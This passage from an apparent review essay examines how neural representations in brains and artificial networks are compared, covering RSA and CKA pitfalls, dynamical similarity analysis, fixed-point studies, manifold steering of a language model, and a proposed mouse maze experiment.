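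If the stretched network copies its inputs to its outputs and receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1), stretching raises the sum in brackets from 4 to 9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1, or about 11.1. Weight noise therefore favours unstretched latent states.

This is the paper's best theoretical support for comparing geometries. Synapses fluctuate, so brains plausibly face the same pressure, and many artificial networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, which has a related effect. In nonlinear networks, the researchers added superfluous units or rescaled existing ones without changing the function the network computed. Noise in the weights then raised the error faster than in the original networks.

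But the proof covers only two-layer linear networks, and Braun and colleagues describe the pressure as a bias that a researcher has to justify in each case. A researcher comparing a maze agent with a mouse would have to give some reason to think that both had reached economical solutions, and that those solutions were economical in the same way.

### Equivalent codes that look different

Even two systems that use the same mechanism can have different geometries. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that encode a direction θ on a ring, such as an animal's heading. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and neuron i fires at the rate

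hᵢ = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)), where θᵢ = φ + 90°(i − 1).

The offset φ rotates all the preferred directions by the same angle. It does not affect how well the neurons encode heading, since h₁ − h₃ is always cos(θ − φ) and h₂ − h₄ is always sin(θ − φ). A linear readout can recover the heading exactly for any φ, provided that its weights rotate by the same angle.

Now compare the responses to four headings that are 90 degrees apart. The dot product of each response with itself is 1, and for opposite headings it is 0. For neighbouring headings it is

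sin φ cos φ,

which runs from 0 to 0.5. When φ is 0, each heading activates a single neuron, and all four responses are 1.41 apart. They form a regular tetrahedron, with no sign of a ring. When φ is 45 degrees, each heading activates two neurons equally. Neighbouring responses are then 1 apart and opposite ones are still 1.41 apart, so the points form a flat square in the right order. Two animals with these codes would have clearly different dissimilarity matrices for the four headings, though they differ only in where the first neuron points.

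Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of the result. Changing the offset is equivalent to relabelling the stimuli. If all headings are equally common and the task is the same for each, relabelling cannot change the average error once the readout has adjusted. The proof allows for noise in the neurons, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus only through the neuron's mean response. The proof does not apply if some headings are special. For example, a mouse that always finds water to the north might benefit more from one offset than another.

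With many broadly tuned neurons the problem almost disappears. If each neuron responds to half the ring and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity between two headings can vary with the offset by at most

(2/n) tan(π/n),

after normalising the responses. This gives 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. But narrower tuning brings the variation back, because fewer neurons then respond to each heading. The researchers also expect that stimuli with more underlying dimensions would need exponentially more neurons.

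Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one network with 15 hidden units, noisy training aligned the units into four directions, which then drifted together. In other networks, a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

The researchers also trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a single image. The CKA between two networks fell as the distance between their offsets grew (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with its offset (0.03). A low score between a model and a brain might therefore reflect an arbitrary offset rather than a difference in how they encode the stimulus. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not always consider this sensitivity a fault, because a researcher may want to know whether individual neurons respond to one direction or to a mixture.

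### Features that take up most of the variance

A geometry can also reflect some of a network's computations more strongly than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to answer two unrelated questions about a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether a particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new strings.

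In a network that gave two answers with the same role in the output, one about an easy feature and one about a hard feature, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, separated by the easy answer alone.

The hard feature mattered despite its small share. The researchers could flip the network's answer to the hard question, without affecting the other answer, by pushing the latent state along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller push than for the easy feature.

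The researchers trace the imbalance to two causes. Networks learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature. To detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can check for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different hidden activity, so the variance involved in computing the hard feature need not track the final answer. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance due to every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

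Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. If an animal rarely meets a predator in its arena, predators might likewise explain little of the variance in its neural activity, even if its behaviour depends heavily on spotting them.

The bias is common but not universal. In some image networks with connections that skip layers, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although shape was harder to learn. In certain networks, randomly silencing units during training slightly favoured the harder feature.

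*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of these biases for neuroscience. Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has the same problem because a few large components can dominate it.

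Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. This is a problem for using inter-animal consistency as a standard for judging models. Two animals may both compute something essential but represent it in incompatible ways, so the measured similarity between them won't reflect it. A model could then match each animal as well as the animals match each other and still lack that computation.

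Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme case from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and the result of each step is also encrypted. The computation is systematic, but its intermediate states are designed to reveal nothing to anyone without the key. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, and nobody suggests the brain works this way. The example shows only that a system can use a variable without representing it in a form that standard analyses would find.

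Two other papers show what similarity scores can miss. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* describes 2022 simulations of two brain zones responding to the same stimuli. The researchers varied how similarly the zones responded to stimulus properties that the model captured, and how much both zones responded to properties that the model missed. RSA scores stayed flat throughout, both between each zone and the model and between the two zones. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that small, unrepresentative groups of neurons or units can produce similar decoding behaviour, and that alignment scores can miss fundamental changes in how a population's neurons divide up the encoding.

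### Confounded stimuli

RSA compares distances between conditions, so it can give a high score to two systems that respond to different properties of the stimuli if those properties vary together. For example, one system might track only a mouse's distance from the entrance of a maze, and another only the time since the mouse entered. As the mouse runs inwards past three nodes at a steady pace, both systems take the values 0, 1, 2, so their dissimilarity matrices are identical and the RSA score is 1. If the recording also includes the run back, the distances are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and the times are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The rank correlation of the two matrices falls to −0.23, although neither system has changed.

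*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls the first result a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect, and demonstrates both in image-recognition networks. One network learned to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. Others learned from the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, whose location indicated the category. These networks relied entirely on the pixel, and without it their accuracy fell to about chance.

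The researchers chose the pixel locations for one of these networks so that categories far apart in the ordinary network had pixels far apart in the image. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between these two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for networks whose pixel locations were unrelated to those distances or reversed them. All the pixel networks had low scores on images without the pixel.

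They then did the same with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that had learned only where to look for the patch matched the neural geometry as closely as a network given standard training on photographs. The monkeys had seen the images without any patches, so the match cannot mean that the neurons and the network used the same feature.

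This shows only what can happen, because the researchers created the confound by copying the brain's distances into the patch locations. Natural confounds are unlikely to be so exact, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary image sets contain similar ones because their categories form hierarchies. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. A system that responds only to texture and a system that responds only to shape could therefore both separate animals from vehicles, and this would count as agreement under RSA.

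Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem, since the held-out images contain the same confound. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues later called for more RSA studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways (*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, 2024). In the maze, the equivalent would be to make the mouse wait at some nodes, which would separate time from distance.

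### Wrong dynamics from few neurons

Researchers often try to get closer to the mechanism by comparing dynamics instead of distances. They fit a recurrent model to the recorded neurons and then study the model's dynamics. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this approach on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

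Both of their main circuits add up an input over time, as an animal might when it accumulates evidence. Their activity z follows

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu,

where u is the input, b sets how it enters the circuit, J contains the connections, and τ is the time over which a single neuron's activity would decay by itself. One circuit is a line attractor. Its connections feed a particular pattern of activity back to itself just strongly enough to cancel the decay, so J has an eigenvalue of 1 and the circuit can hold any value along a line. The other is a feedforward chain, which passes the signal from one pattern of activity to the next. All its eigenvalues are zero, and its memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain.

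The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a model with five latent dimensions. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had the dynamics of a line attractor. The usual measure of this is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the model's two longest time constants, and earlier work treats a value above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in each decayed more than 64 times more slowly than the next, even though the chain itself had no such slow pattern.

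A five-dimensional model is too small to contain a long chain of neurons, so it can retain information for a long time only by feeding activity back to itself. Qian and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which noise drives a chain and the researcher records a fixed number of neighbouring neurons. The last recorded neuron gets its input from a neuron outside the recording. As the chain grows longer, the fitted model increasingly replaces that missing input with a connection from the last recorded neuron to itself, and the model's largest eigenvalue approaches 1.

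The error is mainly to mistake a chain for a line attractor. When the true circuit was close to a perfect line attractor, the fitted model correctly identified it even from 5% of the neurons. We would therefore expect a line attractor in the fitted model if the brain has one, but we might also see one if the brain has a chain. In nonlinear circuits, several popular fitting methods also produced rhythmic cycles that the true circuit did not have.

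The usual way of choosing a model adds to the problem because it favours the line attractor, the simpler model, before anyone has looked at the dynamics. Researchers often pick the smallest number of latent dimensions that explains most of the variance, which for these two circuits would be two at most.

Dinc and colleagues show that a researcher with a very sparse sample of neurons could reconstruct the wrong dynamics, even if they knew exactly how each recorded neuron relates to the latent variables.

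Recovering the hidden states is not enough to establish a shared mechanism either. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested whether models trained on the current injected into a neuron and its resulting voltage could recover the hidden states and dynamics of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic account of how a neuron produces a spike. Adding more current branches to the models made the fitted coordinates vary less between fits, but did not establish that the models had recovered the dynamics, so the fits could agree with one another and still all be wrong.

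### What a match can still rule out

A match can still be evidence for one mechanism over another, to the extent that the first makes it more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictive map would produce a match with probability 0.9 and a simple record of recent turns with probability 0.8. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of the map by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the record of turns would produce a match with probability 0.1 instead, a match multiplies the odds by 9. The mimic effect and the dominance of easy features weaken the evidence by raising the probability of a match under the wrong mechanism.

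Testing a wide range of conditions usually makes it less likely that a model and a brain match while encoding different properties, because two properties that vary together in a few images or on one route are less likely to do so everywhere. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used RSA to compare 180 brain regions per hemisphere with 37 models, some trained on images and others on text. The brain scans came from eight people who had viewed thousands of natural scenes.

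The vision models matched brain geometry best in the regions where that geometry was most similar across people. The language models received captions of the scenes and had learned only to predict the next word. In a region at the side of the brain that responds to bodies and movement, they matched better than the vision models. In early visual areas and in a lower region that responds to scene layout, the language models' scores were close to zero or negative.

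The poor scores count against the idea that any large network trained on rich data will match any part of the brain. They also make it unlikely that activity in the early visual areas is organised like these models' representations of captions. Other studies found matches in the lower region with models trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, so the poor scores do not show that language models in general lack the relevant structure. With two other sets of images, the same areas stood out, but the full division into two routes appeared only with images rich in scenes and social content. This dependence on the stimuli is a reason to treat even a broad match as a result about the conditions tested.

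Researchers disagree about whether convergence across many models adds much evidence. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that all the systems may be converging on the easiest features, in which case each new match repeats the previous one. Alternatively, there may be few efficient ways to solve a hard problem, so systems that solve it would tend to develop similar representations. Ramirez (2026), in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, objects that vision scientists treat agreement across methods and species as a principle when it is only a rule of thumb. Agreement is stronger evidence if the methods could have failed for different reasons, but thirty-seven models tested with the same images and the same score share many of their possible errors.

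Philosophers of science distinguish accounts of how a system could work from accounts of how it actually works. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA cannot establish that a vision network shows how the brain actually recognises objects, partly because it allows different similarity measures. On this view, a network that matches the brain's geometry is a candidate explanation that has passed one test.

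Adding facts about the circuit can reduce the number of candidate mechanisms. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports an automated search for models of a simulated zebrafish brain whose true connections were known. In the simulation, one group of neurons depends on structured input from another. The best unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied on spurious connections within the receiving group. Another model, given which connections existed between the two groups but not their strengths or signs (excitatory or inhibitory), recovered the signs and the pattern of strengths. When the researchers pushed both models into an extreme state, the constrained model settled back much as the true circuit did, while the unconstrained one oscillated.

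## Tests that can tell mechanisms apart

Mechanisms that produce the same geometry can differ in how the state moves from one moment to the next, and in how they respond when a researcher pushes the state somewhere it would not have gone by itself. Researchers can measure both differences, but not from a table of distances alone.

### Comparing the rules of motion

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules by which two systems' states change. The researcher begins by joining each recorded state to several earlier ones:

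X(t) = [x(t), x(t − τ), …, x(t − pτ)],

where τ is the interval between samples and p is the number of earlier states. This step, delay embedding, helps because a single state may not determine what comes next. A pendulum's position at one moment does not reveal which way it is swinging, but two successive positions do. In theory, enough delays can also make up for neurons outside the recording.

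The researcher then reduces these long vectors to r components, rescales the components to equal variance, and fits the matrix A that best predicts each reduced state v from the one before:

v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t).

Neural dynamics are usually nonlinear, but a linear rule can approximate them if the state has enough extra dimensions, which the delays provide. The last step is to align the two systems' matrices:

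d = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖,

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections. C appears on both sides of A_Y because it has to convert both the current state and the next one.

A is the identity matrix for a memory circuit that holds its state on a ring, and a 30-degree rotation for a clock that advances by that angle each step round the same ring. The distance between the two is 0.73. Two clocks that run at the same speed in opposite directions have a distance of 0, because a reflection turns one into the other.

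Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on three kinds of simulated decision circuit: one with two stable states, one with a line attractor, and one whose activity decayed to a single point. They adjusted the inputs until all three had the same average trajectories, then simulated 200 noisy trials from each of 100 circuits per kind. A classifier using DSA distances identified the kind of circuit almost perfectly, while Procrustes distances did not separate the three well. But the Procrustes comparison used only averages, whereas DSA used single trials, which also reflect how each circuit recovers from small disturbances caused by noise. Part of DSA's advantage may therefore come from the richer data.

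A test of the reverse case used 240 networks that had learned to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture. DSA distances were close to zero for every pair, and a classifier could barely use them to tell the architectures apart. All of this evidence comes from simulations, not neural recordings.

The result depends on r, the number of components kept, because keeping too many adds spurious patterns and keeping too few loses real ones. Behrad and colleagues choose r automatically by keeping only components larger than those expected from noise alone. In a test with three true dimensions hidden among 128 measured ones, their method found the correct number under moderate noise.

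Inputs are a more serious problem for a moving animal. *InputDSA* points out that DSA may judge two similar systems to be different only because something drove them differently. The remedy is to fit the effect of the input separately. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) uses the rule

v(t + 1) = A v(t) + B s(t),

where s is the input, and reports one distance for the system's own dynamics and another for the way inputs enter it.

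Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, raise a deeper objection about which alignments DSA allows. Two systems with rules f and g have equivalent dynamics if some reversible relabelling h of the states satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), so that relabelling and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then relabelling. DSA looks for any rotation that aligns the fitted matrices, whether or not it corresponds to such a relabelling. The distance, small or large, therefore doesn't prove whether two systems compute alike.

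They demonstrated the second failure with the equation x → kx(1 − x), using ten values of k. Bending the x-axis leaves the dynamics equivalent, but DSA did not identify the bent copies as equivalent. Their own method did, because it searches only among genuine relabellings. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that contained the right one. A researcher comparing a mouse with a network would have to guess that family.

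### Fixed points in thousands of networks

A network's fixed points are the states that its update rule leaves unchanged. If hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), a fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, x*) for a constant input x*. Close to it, deviations follow

hₜ − h* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h*),

where J contains the rates at which F changes with each unit's activity. The eigenvalues of J describe what happens to a small push. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, the push shrinks to a thousandth of its size in ten steps. With an eigenvalue of 1 it persists, which lets the network store a quantity, and with 1.1 it grows 2.6-fold. A saddle point attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others.

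In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks varied in architecture, activation function, size, penalty on large weights and random seed. In the three-channel memory task, a typical solution had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each possible memory, with saddle points that directed the state from one corner to another. To compare networks, the researchers started each one 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where it went.

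The resulting maps of transitions were very similar across architectures, but the geometry of the activity differed systematically with architecture and activation function. In a task that required adding up a noisy input, an untrained network could correlate more strongly with a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions did with each other. The researchers excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, which made the rest look more uniform.

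The dynamics also differed in some respects. In the adding task, all the architectures approximated a line attractor, but simple recurrent networks stored the sum along one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while networks with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, spread it over many directions.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including path integration, to find out what makes solutions converge. When they made a task harder by adding channels, independently trained networks had more similar dynamics according to DSA but less similar connection weights. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights.

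If nearly every network that solves a hard task develops the same dynamics, we should expect an animal that solves it to have them too, so finding them is only weak evidence about the animal's wiring. Features that vary between networks are more useful for choosing among them. Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found several types of solution for each task studied, some of which became visible only when the networks had to extrapolate beyond their training. Testing the animal and the models in unfamiliar conditions may therefore distinguish between models that agree on the original task.

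### One decision variable, many tuning curves

Finding fixed points requires the system's equations, which researchers have for an artificial network but not for a brain. They can fit equations to spikes, but Qian and colleagues used feedforward chains to show that the fitted equations can have an attractor that the circuit lacks. If the fit assumes linear tuning, the bends in a curved manifold can also appear as extra variables.

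Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, therefore estimated the dynamics and each neuron's tuning together. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green and touched a target on the left or right when ready. The researchers recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. In their model, a decision variable x follows

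dx/dt = −DΦ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t),

where ξ is random noise and D sets its strength. Φ is a potential, a landscape on which x tends to roll downhill. Neuron i fires at an average rate fᵢ(x), and the tuning curve fᵢ can have any shape. A trial ends when x reaches the boundary for "left" or the boundary for "right".

Without further assumptions, stretching the x-axis would give a different landscape and different tuning curves that fit the data equally well. Assuming that the noise has the same strength at every x rules this out, so the model's separation of dynamics from geometry depends partly on that assumption.

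The fit converged for 117 of 128 neurons in one monkey and 67 of 88 in the other. Although the neurons' average responses looked very different, their landscapes were alike, with a mean correlation of 0.86 in one monkey and 0.88 in the other. Each landscape sloped down towards the correct choice and had a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. Easier checkerboards gave a steeper slope and a higher barrier. On this account, an error happens when noise carries x over the barrier.

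Neurons with similar landscapes could still be at different values of x on the same trial, so the researchers also fitted one shared x to all the neurons in a session. They then predicted each neuron's activity from the others. In one monkey this worked better than using the neuron's own average response, but in the other the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The shared variable predicted the monkeys' choices with median accuracies of 90% and 73%, higher than those of a decoder trained on the choices themselves.

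In a classic model of decisions, two pools of neurons suppress each other until one wins. When Genkin and colleagues fitted their equations to spikes from a simulation of this model, they found the same kind of single-barrier landscape as in the premotor data. But the simulated activity spans only two dimensions, because neurons within a pool share one tuning curve, while the premotor activity spans many. The researchers then built a network with the same attractor dynamics distributed over units with varied tuning, and its geometry was closer to the brain's.

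A researcher who compared only distances might therefore have rejected the two-pool model for the wrong reason. The result favours an attractor over the older proposals of steady ramping or sudden steps, which predict different landscapes. But it is an inference from recordings and does not identify the connections that create the barrier.

### Making an animal leave its manifold

In Sadtler and colleagues' brain-computer interface experiment, monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex, through a decoder that the experimenters could change. A simplified example has only two neurons, which normally rise and fall together. If the cursor first moves right when their summed activity rises, the experimenters could reverse the decoder so that the cursor moves left, and the monkey can solve this with patterns it already produces. If the cursor instead follows the difference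 between the two neurons' activity, the monkey has to make one fire without the other.

Feulner, Perich and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning*. Monkeys mastered new decoders of the first kind within minutes. They could not learn the second kind in one session, and in later work they needed just over nine days of gradual training on average. The manifold therefore constrained the activity over minutes, but not permanently.

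A stable manifold during fast learning is weak evidence that the connections within the motor cortex have stayed the same. Feulner and colleagues tested this with a network that had one module for the premotor cortex and one for the primary motor cortex. They trained it to make reaches, then rotated the required movements by 30 degrees, a change to which monkeys adapt within tens of trials. In one version, only connections upstream of the two modules could change, and in the other, only connections within them could. Both versions adapted with average weight changes of 1–2%, and both largely preserved the pattern of correlations between units that defines the manifold.

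The simulations also suggested how to tell the two explanations apart. With rotations of 60 or 90 degrees, upstream learning changed the correlations in both modules, but local learning changed them only in the primary motor module. An experimenter could repeat the monkey task with larger rotations and look for this difference.

### Silencing cells in a fitted network

Feulner and colleagues' network learned a task, whereas a network fitted to recordings can make predictions about particular cells. In *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) fitted 20 networks to 355 neurons from three areas of the macaque brain, with one unit per neuron. Some of the neurons were mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps an object and when it watches someone else do so. The networks' activity correlated with the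 recordings at 0.94 on average.

The researchers then silenced chosen units by setting them to zero, and trained a classifier to tell from the network's activity whether the signal had been to grasp or to hold still. In the parietal area, silencing 16 or more excitatory mirror neurons impaired classification of observed actions more than silencing the same number of other excitatory neurons. In the two frontal areas, non-mirror neurons mattered more for the monkey's own actions. Silencing inhibitory neurons had the largest effect in all three areas.

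Experimenters cannot yet silence only mirror neurons in a monkey, but they can silence a whole area with a drug. They could therefore silence the parietal area in the model, predict how activity in the frontal areas will change, and test that prediction by silencing the same area in the animal. The comparison should exclude the silenced units, because decoding may drop only from losing the information they carried, even if they did not influence any other units.

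All 20 networks had the same missing neurons and the same assumed inputs, so their agreement is not enough to establish the prediction. The animal experiment could expose an error they share.

### Steering a language model along a curve

In an artificial network, a researcher can set the entire internal state and observe the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activity in one layer over all the questions with the same answer. The averages for the seven days lay in calendar order around a loop. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's output probabilities. The output probabilities also formed a loop, because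 the model gave some probability to neighbouring days.

To move the model from one answer to another, the researchers replaced its activity with a series of 50 points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within about a fifth of a radius of the centre, far from the state for any day.

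Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days. The table shows the total deviation, summed along the path, of the outputs from those the model produces naturally.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
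| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for internal states that would produce it. For days of the week, these states followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Limiting the search to dimensions chosen when fitting the curve probably helped the curve's fit, but the straight line lay in the same space.

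In a task resembling the maze, the model read a random walk on a five-by-five grid with an arbitrary word for each location, and its states formed a curved sheet. Moving along one direction of the sheet shifted the predicted location horizontally on the grid but barely changed its vertical position, while moving along another shifted it vertically with little horizontal change.

One test used an agent-like model that predicts video of a car in a valley. States along the curve produced images of a car moving smoothly uphill, while states along the straight path produced a blurred car that then jumped. These images are better evidence than the match between the two fitted curves, because the researchers computed the model's "output" probabilities from distances between its internal states.

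Other work supports the same conclusion. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering a language model in a straight line pushed its predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along the manifold kept them closer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the largest gains where the activity is most curved, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. These methods need some knowledge of the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier versions required labelled averages and a known order, and introduces one that requires neither.

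The interventions show that the later layers respond to where the state lies on the curve, which a high similarity score could not have shown. It is less certain that they use the curve's shape. A straight path takes the network into states it has never encountered, where its later layers might respond erratically whether or not they use that shape. One control would join neighbouring averages with short straight segments. If that path worked as well as the smooth curve, staying near states the network normally occupies would be enough to explain the curve's advantage over the straight path. Steering in an earlier layer would also help, because the main experiments used layer 28 of 32, where the model may have already finished the calculation and be preparing its answer.

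### A test plan for the maze

Shilova and colleagues' networks had more orderly latent states when their training paths covered the maze more broadly. The simplest neural test is to record from the hippocampus in freely exploring mice and correlate each animal's visitation entropy with its neural geometry. With ten mice, only a correlation above 0.63 would be significant at the usual threshold. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 mice. Even then, broad explorers might differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as speed or thirst, so the main experiment should control where the mice can go.

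Two doors, at the first two junctions, can confine a mouse to one quarter of the maze. It would still have 33 of the 127 nodes, including 16 dead ends, and 64 of the 252 possible moves. The water port should be in this quarter for every group. If the free and restricted mice take the same number of steps, the restricted mice will make each move in the shared quarter about four times as often. The plan therefore needs three groups:

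| Group | Area | Steps | Practice at each shared move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | One quarter | 10,000 | About 156 times |
| Free, equal steps | Whole maze | 10,000 | About 40 times |
| Free, equal practice | Whole maze | 40,000 | About 159 times |

Mice would take two or three nights to make 40,000 steps at the pace of those in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Each group's sessions should span the same number of nights, so that all the groups have equal time to form memories.

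In the test, doors would guide every mouse from the entrance to each of the 16 dead ends in the shared quarter and back. One round takes 192 moves, so ten rounds would take 1,920, or about 12% of a typical night's steps. Each round crosses the first corridor 16 times in each direction but the last corridor before each dead end only once, so the researcher should keep ten crossings of each corridor in each direction and use cross-validated distances. Guiding every mouse through the same moves also prevents differences in input from appearing as differences in dynamics.

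Before recording, the researcher should train the maze model on each mouse's path from several random starts, freeze its weights, run it through the same 192 moves and write down its predictions. These predictions cannot be taken from the published results, because Shilova and colleagues scored each learner on its own path. The researcher should also run an untrained network and a simple code for position through the same moves. If these predict the same neural distances as the trained model, the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

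Depth order, separation of inward from outward moves, and tortuosity would then have clear interpretations:

| Result on the shared moves | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both free groups have more orderly activity than the restricted group | Broad experience organises even the familiar part of the map |
| The restricted and equal-practice groups match, and the equal-steps group is less orderly | Practice at each move matters, and breadth adds little |
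| The equal-practice group is most orderly, then the restricted group | Breadth and practice both contribute |
| All three groups match | The geometry probably comes from the maze or the mouse's movements |

The last result would count against the model's prediction only if the recordings could detect the predicted difference. Splitting each mouse's neurons and trials in half would show how large a difference must be for the recordings to detect it.

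Pairs of dead ends that share a junction allow a sharper test of one rival, the basic successor representation, which gives both dead ends the same state. The version that counts the current visit places them 1.41 apart. Neither prediction depends on how the mouse has explored. A neural distance reliably above zero would rule out the basic version as a full account of the activity, and a distance that changed with exploration would count against both versions.

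If the groups differ, the researcher can fit the rule with separate terms for state and input, using the current node and the chosen action as the input. If the geometry differs between the groups but neither term differs much, that would suggest that exploration changed how the neurons encode the maze more than how their state evolves.

An experiment like the steering of Llama could test whether the mouse uses this geometry. The midpoint of a straight line between the neural states for two distant dead ends is a mixture of the two patterns, while the midpoint of the route through the maze is the pattern for a junction between them. An experimenter could use light to activate either the mixture or the junction pattern, with the same number of cells, just before the mouse chooses a turn. This would probably require a virtual copy of the maze, since Robinson and colleagues activated place cells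 in mice on a virtual track. If the neural map guides the choice, the junction pattern should make the mouse turn as it normally does at that junction, while the mixture should make its choices erratic or send it towards one of the dead ends. If both patterns had the same effect, the experiment would not show that the route-like arrangement of the states plays a role in the mouse's choice.
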